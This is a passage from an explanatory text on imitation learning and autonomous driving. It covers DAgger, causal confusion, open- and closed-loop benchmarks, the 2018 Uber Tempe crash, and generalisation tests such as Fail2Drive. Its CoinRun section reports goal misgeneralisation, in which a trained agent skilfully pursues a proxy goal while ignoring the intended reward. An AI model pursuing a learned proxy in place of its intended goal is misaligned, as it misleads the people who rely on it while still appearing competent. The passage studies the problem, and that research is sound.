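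The ε in this bound is also harder to make small, because the policy has to be accurate in the states it reaches itself as well as those the expert reaches. In DAgger's guarantee, ε is the lowest average error that any policy of the chosen type could achieve across all the states visited. A model too simple to represent both normal driving and recoveries would have a large ε however many corrections it received.

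Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a simple linear controller. Training on extra laps of human driving did not reduce falls off the track, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart never fell off after 15 rounds of corrections. In a Mario game, the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no example of getting free.

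In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found the same benefit in a modern driving model. They studied 269 turns at junctions in three photorealistic closed-loop simulators, starting from an open-source lane-keeping model. In one of the simulators, AlpaSim, that model made only 19% of the turns. Training on recorded drives raised this to 51%, and a DAgger stage, which used a computed path back to the human driver's line as the expert, raised it to 76%. The DAgger stage also added hand-written speed rules, so they removed each part separately. Removing the samples from the policy's own states lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points in each simulator. Removing the speed rules made little difference to the turns.

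The training states have to be ones that the policy actually reaches. Gao and colleagues also pushed the car off its line on purpose and trained the model to return. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a copy trained equally long without the new data. But it completed no more ordinary turns than the copy on any simulator, and on one simulator its success rate was 17 points lower. This was a single training run, so the size of that loss is uncertain. DAgger is hard to use on real roads because someone has to let an unfinished policy get into dangerous situations. *What can human supervisors make up for, and what do they hide?* covers the corrections that people give to deployed fleets.

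### When the growth is milder or worse

The T²ε bound comes from counting mistakes per step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses whole drives instead. Let δ be the probability that the policy departs from the expert at least once during a drive. Only drives with a departure add loss, and each adds at most T, so the expected extra loss is at most Tδ. In the per-step analysis, δ could be as large as Tε, which produces the second factor of T. The paper proves that plain imitation can reduce δ to the order of log|Π|/n, where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of candidate policies, however long the demonstrations are. The extra loss then grows in proportion to T rather than T².

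The result requires training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. It also requires that every step use the same parameters, that the candidate policies include the expert's own, and that the expert be deterministic. The quadratic growth returns if each step has separate parameters, and it can return if the expert sometimes acts at random. When the conditions hold, querying the expert during training has no guaranteed advantage. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

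Human drivers fit these conditions poorly, since the same person does different things at the same junction. Foster and colleagues accept that plain imitation is probably unstable in practice and that querying the expert probably helps, and they say that existing theory is too coarse to explain either. A reply, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), shows that if the expert is noisy, the error of any method that learns only from recordings can grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case.

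The favourable result also relies on the policy matching the expert exactly. That is possible when the choice is between left, right and straight on, but a policy that outputs a steering angle will never match the expert's to the last decimal, so δ is 1 and the bound is useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error itself can be large, not just the bound. Even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic, a smooth and deterministic imitator's error in use can be exponentially larger in T than its error on the expert's data. A deviation that grows by 5% a step, for example, is more than 17,000 times as large after 200 steps.

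The proof uses two systems whose demonstrations are indistinguishable. Each has its own expert, whose corrections keep that system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. A smooth policy that fits the demonstrations well makes at least one of the systems unstable, so tiny errors compound. In a simulation of such a system, a policy that did nothing ended up closer to the target than any learned policy.

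The proof still allows some ways to avoid exponential growth. Plain imitation works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the ideal path. More complex policies can also avoid it, including those that use action chunking, which means committing to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) describes a setting where the errors of a one-step policy can grow as 2^T, but chunks of k actions limit the growth to the order of (k + 1)^(T/k). Over 20 steps, this is about a million for single actions and about 3,000 for chunks of four. However, the robot does not react to anything new until it finishes the chunk. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

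### Extra inputs that make driving worse

A policy can also fail in closed loop because it relies on the wrong input. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. On the road, the light comes on only if the policy brakes, so a policy that waits for the light never starts braking. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake when it sees a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

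This is related to the shortcuts in the previous section, but here the cue can fail without the car going anywhere new. In the recordings, the expert's braking switched the light on. Once the policy is driving, its own actions control the light, so the light is no longer linked to the pedestrian.

The policy's previous action is a common cue of this kind. If a car waits 30 seconds at a red light while a recorder stores ten actions a second, a policy that repeats its last action is right on 299 of the 300 records, but it never moves off. Many driving policies receive recent images or speeds, which reveal the previous action. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving experiment in the game GTA V, in which two policies differed only in whether they received the car's recent path. The policy with the path predicted held-out human actions better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against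 0.989 (lower is better). But it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3). It also had more collisions, but the counts varied so much that this difference is less certain.

De Haan and colleagues printed the previous action in a corner of the screen in several Atari games. In Pong, this lowered the policy's error on held-out demonstrations but also its score in play. To fix this, they trained one network that could work with any subset of the inputs, then found the right subset by running the policies or by asking the expert about a few chosen states. This took far fewer expert queries than DAgger.

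*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) still lists copying the expert's previous action and relying on the car's own motion among the reasons why learned planners fail. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, found a version of this problem in robot arms. They add a small network that corrects a large frozen model, and train it on the difference between the human operator's action and the large model's. If the small network receives the large model's action as an input, it can learn to subtract that action. It then has to learn the operator's whole action from scratch, without using anything the large model had learned. Guo and colleagues proved that this happens with any amount of data, and avoided it by withholding that input.

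They also mention a dissenting view that such failures come from covariate shift driven by the policy's own errors rather than from causal confusion. The two explanations are hard to separate because de Haan and colleagues themselves think causal confusion is often why the shift does harm. Corrections in the states the learner itself reaches help under either explanation, whereas removing an input helps only if the policy was misusing it.

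### A competent policy with the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning trains a policy in the states that its own actions lead to, so the policy largely avoids the mismatch that DAgger repairs. It can still fail in a different way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Levels are generated afresh, so the agent can't memorise them, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end.

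Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on game levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. The agent learned to go right. When the coin was moved, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

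The agent's behaviour suggested that it had learned to go right, but it might instead have been heading for the wall that closes each level. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. The part that chooses actions had therefore learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, while the part that estimates reward had learned to associate reward with the wall.

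Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But in both studies the researchers knew which cue to vary. Both studies also used small networks in a simple game, so they show that the failure is possible but not how often it occurs in robots.

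Causal confusion and goal misgeneralisation both arise when the training data fits two rules equally well, but testers would notice them in different ways. The car that waits for its own brake light fails as soon as it drives itself, even on a familiar street, so an ordinary closed-loop test exposes the problem. The CoinRun agent passes every closed-loop test in which the coin is at the end. It fails only after its environment changes, and its movements still look as competent as before. Similarly, a delivery robot that had learned "go to the front door" instead of "go to the customer" would drive competently past a customer waiting at the gate.

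### Why recorded drives can rank policies wrongly

Open-loop tests are quick and repeatable, so developers use them widely to compare driving policies. The oldest kind measures the distance between the path a policy proposes and the path the human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this distance with closed-loop driving scores for seven published methods and found no significant correlation. The method with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score.

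NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, checks whether a vehicle following a four-second plan would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between its scores and closed-loop scores for eight methods. One very cautious method ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in the closed-loop benchmark, because the latter penalises slow driving and not because errors accumulated.

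The results for turns alone are less encouraging. Gao and colleagues took four released models whose plans succeeded on 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns and tested them on turns in closed loop. The table gives the overall NAVSIM score and the percentage of turns passed in each simulator. The human row is a replay of the recorded drive.

| Driver | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
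| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Human replay | 94.5 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

The four models rank in exactly the opposite order on AlpaSim and NAVSIM. On AlpaSim, the lower three are too close to separate with 57 turns, but garage is clearly ahead despite having the lowest NAVSIM score. On HUGSIM, WA-JEPA comes first. Models tended to do best in the simulator their developers had reported results on, so a single closed-loop ranking is also unreliable.

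Gao and colleagues traced part of the gap to states the policy reached by itself. Inside junctions, the garage model planned a path more than a metre off the human's on 2–3% of frames when it started from positions the human driver had occupied, and on 12% when it started from positions it had reached by itself. Turning the car by 4° at the entry to a junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. A human driver would easily correct such an error, but the models corrected it too little. When the researchers rotated each plan to compensate for the car's heading error, about half of the failed turns succeeded.

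Open-loop and closed-loop scores also disagree for reasons other than accumulated error. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop scores often penalise a safe plan because it differs from what the human did, and that other road users in a recording don't react to the plan. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) adds that a plan can score well and still be hard for the car's controller to follow. A policy may even score well in open-loop tests without seeing the road. In *Driving on Memory* (2026), planners without cameras fell much further behind a camera-based planner in closed-loop tests than in open-loop ones.

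Closed-loop tests also have a weakness, because someone must decide how the other road users behave. HUGSIM inserts scripted vehicles in 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios one of them steers into the car under test. Gao and colleagues report that a replay of the human drive, which cannot react, scores 0.88 out of 1 without these vehicles and 0.15 with them. A policy's score therefore depends partly on which behaviours the simulator's builders included.

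## What is lost when the world is modelled as a fixed set of parts?

The builders of a driving simulator decide what other road users can do in it, and a car's software engineers make a similar decision about the real street. Reductionist modelling means describing a system or its surroundings as a fixed list of parts that people can analyse separately. Engineers do this when they choose the classes of object a car can recognise and the variables its modules pass to one another, and when they check its safety one component at a time.

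### Classes, interfaces and components

A typical object detector computes a score z_i for each class on its list and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

The probabilities over the listed classes always add up to 1, so a 90% probability of "car" for the horse-drawn carriage mentioned earlier means only that it looks more like a car than like a cyclist or a pedestrian. With an added "other" class, the classifier no longer has to pick one of these. But a fallen ladder, a deer and a man carrying a mattress then share one label, so the planner can't use the label to predict how differently they will move.

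Information is also lost between modules. Suppose the car's action depends only on the message that perception sends to the planner. If two scenes produce the same message, the car does the same thing in both, whichever planner is used. For example, if the message gives only each object's class, position and velocity, it is the same for a pedestrian standing at the kerb watching the traffic as for one standing there looking at a phone. Training the planner on more data can't help it distinguish them, because the message doesn't include what they are looking at.

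Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is the standard way to check safety component by component. Analysts list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects of each failure. The resulting table includes a camera that goes dark, but omits a collision caused by the interaction of a camera, a planner and a brake that all work as specified.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the car's software did in the last seconds before the crash. The car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), because it was on a route Uber had mapped, the road was dry and had street lighting,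 and the car stayed below Uber's 45 mph limit for tests.

The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". To predict where an object would go, it combined the object's recent positions with a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could project their path from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

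The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the end.

| Seconds to impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
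| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time. Each time the software relabelled her, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown this, and when it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle, it expected her to travel along the road. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds before impact that was no longer possible.

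The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the software gave the operator no warning when the emergency began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the speed of impact. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began a plan to slow down gradually.

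The suppression was a bad design, but removing it would not have been enough to prevent the collision. The software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would probably still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, compared with the actual 39. When the label first changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 160 feet away, based on its recorded speeds. It could have stopped in about 140 feet under the same braking limits, so a correct prediction at that point would have left just enough room.

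The last safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. When police drove the same car at the crash site at the same time of night, the driver could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

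The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017. A camera recorded the operator, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the recordings of her before the crash. *What can human supervisors make up for, and what do they hide?* covers research on supervisors' attention.

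Uber knew that people cross the road away from crosswalks. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and the company trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. But its software had no goal to represent a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and driving the route more times could not add one.

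After the crash, Uber added crossing the road to the possible goals of pedestrians and kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It also removed the suppression and let braking build up four times as fast. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the impact would have happened and stopped in time. This is good evidence that the changes fixed the known fault, but we can infer little from it about how the software would handle the next situation missing from the list, since the engineers made the changes with this crash in mind.

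### Why the list is never complete

Uber's engineers could add jaywalking once they saw that it was missing. Decision theorists have long asked whether someone could keep making such additions until nothing was missing. *Foundations of Statistics*, by the statistician Leonard Savage (1972), describes a decision as a table whose columns are possible states of the world and whose rows are available acts. In his example, you have broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With two states (good or rotten) and three acts, the table has six entries. If you also don't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, there are four states. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number of states, so 20 questions give more than a million.

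Taken to its limit, this approach would require a person to choose a single plan that covers every contingency for the rest of their life. Savage calls that "utterly ridiculous" and says people can't even plan a picnic this way. They have to work in a "small world", which leaves out most distinctions between states. He could give no general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

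A small world can also be misleading while looking perfectly consistent. Suppose that Ann thinks there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. An umbrella is worth 10 to her if it rains and 2 if it doesn't. She can have a ticket that pays an umbrella if it rains or one that pays an umbrella if it stays dry. The first is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to her and the second 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so she takes the first. An observer who treats the umbrella as a prize of fixed value will conclude that Ann thinks rain is likelier than not. Savage derived the probability that such a model assigns to an event B:

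Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

Here P is the person's real probability, and h − g is the difference in value between the two prizes, an umbrella and nothing. For rain, Q is 3/4.4, or 68%. Q equals P only if the prizes differ by the same amount on average whether or not B happens, and nobody can check this without looking outside the small world. Savage thought the danger of being misled this way was remote, but admitted he had no practical test for it. A planner that gives hard braking one fixed penalty makes the same simplification, because the actual harm depends on whether a lorry is close behind.

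Savage's rules require choices to be consistent with one another, but do not require the probabilities behind them to be accurate. Bayes' rule uses new evidence to shift probability between states already in the model. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Ken Binmore (2017) argues that when something happens whose implications nobody had worked out, it can be rational to rethink the model instead of just updating it. Savage was writing about people, but Binmore's conclusion applies to machines too.

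The computer scientist John McCarthy met a related difficulty, which he called the qualification problem in *Circumscription*, when he tried to express common sense in logic. To cross a river by rowboat, people need oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. However many such conditions a programmer lists, someone can think of another.

He illustrated it with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A standard program records only the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the task is to get from 331 to 000. In the paper's section *Missionaries and Cannibals*, someone proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, and then objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it. The puzzle's wording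 doesn't rule out a bridge, a leak or a sea monster, but the program's three numbers cannot represent them.

McCarthy proposed a rule of conjecture called circumscription, by which a program assumes that nothing prevents the boat's use except what follows from the facts it has. If a leak is added to those facts, the program withdraws the conclusion that the boat is usable. He stressed that in real life the assumption is only a hypothesis. He also argued that using probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because nobody can give a sea monster a low probability before including sea monsters among the possibilities.

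Circumscription works only if the program has a general category for "something wrong with the boat", and such a category is useful only if the program responds cautiously to whatever falls into it. Uber's "other" class was a category of this kind, but the software treated anything in it as static.

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons why designers of autonomous systems will always miss something. After a system's release, people will invent new objects, owners will use the system in places its developers didn't know, and attackers will look for what the developers overlooked. Developers also leave out unlikely events to save money, and the events they do consider combine in too many ways to test. A year earlier, David Harel, Assaf Marron and Joseph Sifakis had argued that autonomous systems need a new engineering foundation, which they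 called "autonomics".

Marron and colleagues nevertheless think that designers can prepare for events they haven't predicted. They recommend broad rules such as slowing down when the system can't interpret what is happening, or probing an unknown object to see whether it is an empty box. Someone still has to define "can't interpret" in terms of sensor data. This would have been feasible in Tempe, where the label changed several times in about a second, but a car that slowed for every unstable label might brake constantly. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the braking delay, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. The recommendations came from discussions with professionals and a student workshop, and the paper includes no experiments.

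### How many responses a controller needs

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby proved a limit on what any controller can do with few responses. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, published in 1956, he imagines a table with a row for each of r disturbances and a column for each of c responses. Each cell contains the outcome of one combination. Suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that a single response never gives the same result for two disturbances. Any one outcome then appears at most c times in the whole table. Covering all r rows therefore takes at least r/c different outcomes. In logarithms,

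V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

where V_O, V_D and V_R are the logarithms of the number of outcomes, disturbances and responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. A photographer who faces 20 subjects that each need a different exposure and focus must have a camera with at least 20 settings.

The law also applies to the interface between two modules. A planner that receives only four different messages can make at most four different responses. If 12 situations each need their own response, at least three different outcomes will occur, however good the planner is, and at most one of them can be the desired one.

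But the condition that outcomes never repeat is a strong one, since stopping is the right response to a ladder, a deer and a sofa in the road. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* also shows that if one response can give the same outcome for up to k disturbances, the minimum falls from r/c to r/(kc). A cautious stop has a large k, so it is a good fallback, although it is a bad response on a level crossing. *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term for buffering, which is protection that needs no active response, such as a soft bumper. Designers can also reduce the number of disturbances, as Uber did when it resumed testing on a one-mile loop.

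The law gives a minimum number of distinctions without identifying which ones matter. In Tempe, the messages between modules could describe an enormous number of different scenes, but they lost the fact that the "vehicle", the "bicycle" and the "other" were the same moving thing.

### Accidents in which the parts work

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents often arise from interactions between parts that each do what their designers specified. She treats safety as a control problem. Analysts using her method list the commands that people and software can give, and ask when giving or withholding each one would be dangerous.

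DNV's *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, an essay from a Norwegian company that certifies ships and other engineered systems, makes a similar case against relying on FMEA. The effect of a failure depends on the state of the rest of the system and its surroundings, so analysts would have to consider every failure in every possible state. FMEA also overlooks hazards that arise without any failure, often from a missing or wrong requirement. DNV accepts that component analysis can be adequate for simple systems. For complex ones, it recommends several models that together cover the parts, their relationships, the processes that drive them and the environment.

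The Tempe crash supports much of this argument. The driving system reported no sensor or system faults, and inspectors found no mechanical defects. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Each system could work alone, but combining them led the engineers to remove a layer of protection. Volvo later simulated its system in 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars, set a priority rule and left both systems on.

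The classifier did give wrong labels, and the operator didn't watch the road. A component analysis could have listed both failures but would have been less likely to connect them. Braking suppression was tolerable only if the operator was watching, and Uber assessed the two separately enough to remove the second operator while keeping the suppression.

A systems analysis could have drawn attention to this combination, but only if someone had thought to ask about it. DNV concedes that its framework doesn't guarantee finding every hazard, and the essay gives no evidence on how many more hazards analysts find when they use it. A systems model, like a test plan, can also omit the same things the design overlooked.

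### What decomposition makes possible

The best argument for dividing a system into parts is that engineers can then verify it. Suppose three modules each have 1,000 relevant cases. Testing them separately takes 3,000 tests, while testing every combination takes a billion. Engineers can also prove that a planner avoids collisions whenever its input meets some condition A, and then try to show that perception always meets A. Without the second step, the proof doesn't show that the whole system avoids collisions. If A includes "each object keeps its identity over time", a planner could pass verification and still have hit the woman in Tempe, because perception did not meet that condition.

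Separate modules also help after an accident. The NTSB could reconstruct the crash because the software recorded a named class and a predicted path at each moment. Investigators could identify the discarded positions, and engineers could repair that one fault.

### Maps without classes and labels without a fixed list

Engineers can rely less on a fixed list of objects and still build the system from modules. An occupancy map divides the space around a car into small cells and estimates whether something fills each one, and many versions also estimate how the contents are moving. The planner can then avoid an object before the perception module has identified it, since a carriage, a mattress and a person with a bicycle all appear as filled space. The system in Tempe discarded an object's tracking history when its label changed, whereas a map without labels could have shown something moving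 steadily across the lanes.

However, an occupancy map alone doesn't show how things behave. A plastic bag and a rock can fill the same cells. A child and a bollard at the kerb may both be still, but only the child might run out. The map can also miss hazards, such as a hanging cable thinner than a cell or wet concrete that looks like ordinary flat road. A learned model usually estimates the occupancy, and it can miss shapes unlike those in its training data.

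Open-vocabulary perception still labels objects, but not from a fixed list. It uses a vision-language model, which converts images and text into vectors. If u is the vector for part of an image and v the vector for a phrase, the model scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|). An engineer can then search for "person pushing a bicycle" without collecting examples and retraining the detector.

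Someone still has to supply the phrase, or a second model has to generate it. The training data also limits how good the match can be, and a new label doesn't give the planner a prediction of how the object will behave. In Tempe, the software would not have assigned the woman a goal of crossing even if it had labelled her correctly. A stable "pedestrian" label would probably still have helped, because the software would have kept her earlier positions and could have projected her path from her speed.

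### Learning the interface

End-to-end learning goes further and trains one network to produce a driving plan from sensor input. In the notation used earlier, engineers no longer choose h by hand. Training adjusts h and g together, so the network can keep any detail of the scene that improves its predictions, including where a pedestrian is looking. This removes a limitation of the hand-designed pipeline, which loses a useful detail if nobody gave it a variable.

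But training preserves a distinction only if the distinction improves performance on the training data. If that data contains few people pushing bicycles across the road, the network can represent them almost the same way as cyclists riding along it, with little effect on its score. The planning part of the network then has the same problem as before, because h(x₁) and h(x₂) are nearly equal. The shortcuts described earlier can also lead the network to preserve the wrong details, such as the car's own previous action.

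These gaps are harder to find than a missing class. Anyone who read Uber's design could have seen that the system did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. No comparable document lists what a trained network fails to distinguish, so engineers have to change the situation and check whether the driving changes as it should. Some end-to-end policies fail to stop even for a blocked road, as *How much do driving and robot policies lose when the test situation changes?* describes.

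## How much do driving and robot policies lose when the test situation changes?

Engineers can find out which differences affect a trained network by running it twice in the same place and changing one thing between the runs. If a car brakes for a pedestrian but not for a pig crossing at the same spot in the same traffic, replacing the pedestrian with the pig caused the failure. In this paired test, the generalisation gap is the drop in score from the familiar run to the changed one. Without the pairing, a low score on roads with pigs might be due to sharper bends on those roads.

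### Paired routes in a driving simulator

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduces a paired test in CARLA, the standard open-source simulator in driving research. Earlier CARLA tests typically reuse training scenarios, so a model can pass them from memory. The new test has 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 metres, in a large simulated town. One route in each pair contains only standard CARLA situations, and the other keeps the same road and traffic but adds one change from 17 new scenario classes, such as animals crossing, cars parked at odd angles and completely blocked roads.

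The table gives success rates in per cent for seven learned models, each run with three random seeds. The last row is a planner that follows hand-written rules.

| Model | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0% |
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7% |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2% |
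| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8% |

The learned models' success rate fell by 22.8% on average, or about 15 percentage points. Models that did well on the familiar routes mostly did well on the changed ones too, roughly as the linear relationship found for image classifiers would suggest. But the top four ranked differently on the changed routes, and the gap between them narrowed from 14 points to 6. With 100 changed routes, a 6-point gap could easily be due to chance, so scores on the familiar routes were little help in choosing between these four.

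Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the rule-based planner's rules to cover the new scenarios, partly so that they could use it to check that each scenario was solvable. The planner also received every object's exact position from the simulator instead of having to find objects with sensors. Its performance barely dropped, which shows that a driver with perfect information and the right rules can complete nearly all the routes, but not that rules generalise better than learning. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner, also received exact positions and still lost almost a third of its success rate, so poor perception cannot explain its failures.

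### Changes that call for new behaviour

The effect varies widely around the average, depending on the kind of change. Gerstenecker and colleagues scored the four strongest learned models by the harmonic mean of their success rate and a driving score, which accounts for infractions. The table gives the average relative change in this combined score.

| What the changed route tests | Example | Change |
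|---|---|---|
| Ignoring something irrelevant | Roadworks beside the road | −4% |
| Braking for something unfamiliar | An animal in place of a pedestrian | −7% |
| Steering around something unfamiliar | A car parked at an odd angle | −34% |
| Doing something new | Waiting at a fully blocked road | −54% |

In the blocked-road scenario, lorries, vans or hay bales fill the whole road, and the car should stop until they disappear after 60 seconds. In one run, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle in its path but still planned to drive on at full speed. PlanT's combined score fell by 69.5%, although its input included the exact positions of the obstacles.

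The most extreme version is a wall across the road, usually printed with a full-size photograph of a road. All four models fell from a combined score of around 100 to zero. SimLingo, which drives from a single front camera, planned a path along the road in the photograph and identified a car in it. A human driver might also mistake the photograph for a road, and real streets have no such walls, but the models also failed at the one wall in five that was plain brick. TransFuser++ failed even though it also has lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and detects a solid surface whatever is printed on it.

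When pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of these runs. Its written descriptions of its own driving often mentioned a car or cyclist that was not there. It had apparently learned to follow vehicles but not pedestrians.

Some of the failures look like the shortcuts described earlier. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign from roadworks, TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33 to zero. PlanT's score fell from 100 to zero when they removed the cones and left the sign. In both cases the obstruction was still there, but the cue that had triggered a lane change in training was gone. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were also more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, which have long, visible legs as people do, than to pigs and crocodiles.

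These drops reflect added difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. The wall, the blocked road and the pedestrians in the lane are each compared with the same stretch of road with nothing in the way, which is easier even for a driver who has seen both. The roadworks pairs isolate unfamiliarity better because the car has to go around an obstruction on both routes. Scoring rules also affect the size of the drop. When snow or stickers partly covered stop signs, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of runs. It still recognised the signs, but CARLA penalised it for stopping too far back from the line, which is hardly dangerous.

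### Robot arms that repeat what they practised

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model and fine-tune it on demonstrations of robot tasks. SimLingo is a driving model of this kind, but most of the evidence on how these models perform when the situation changes comes from robot arms.

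These robot arms are usually tested on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023 with 40 tabletop tasks, where the best policies succeed in more than 95% of attempts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO tests policies on the tasks they trained on, with the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice, so a policy can get a nearly perfect score by replaying the demonstrated movements.

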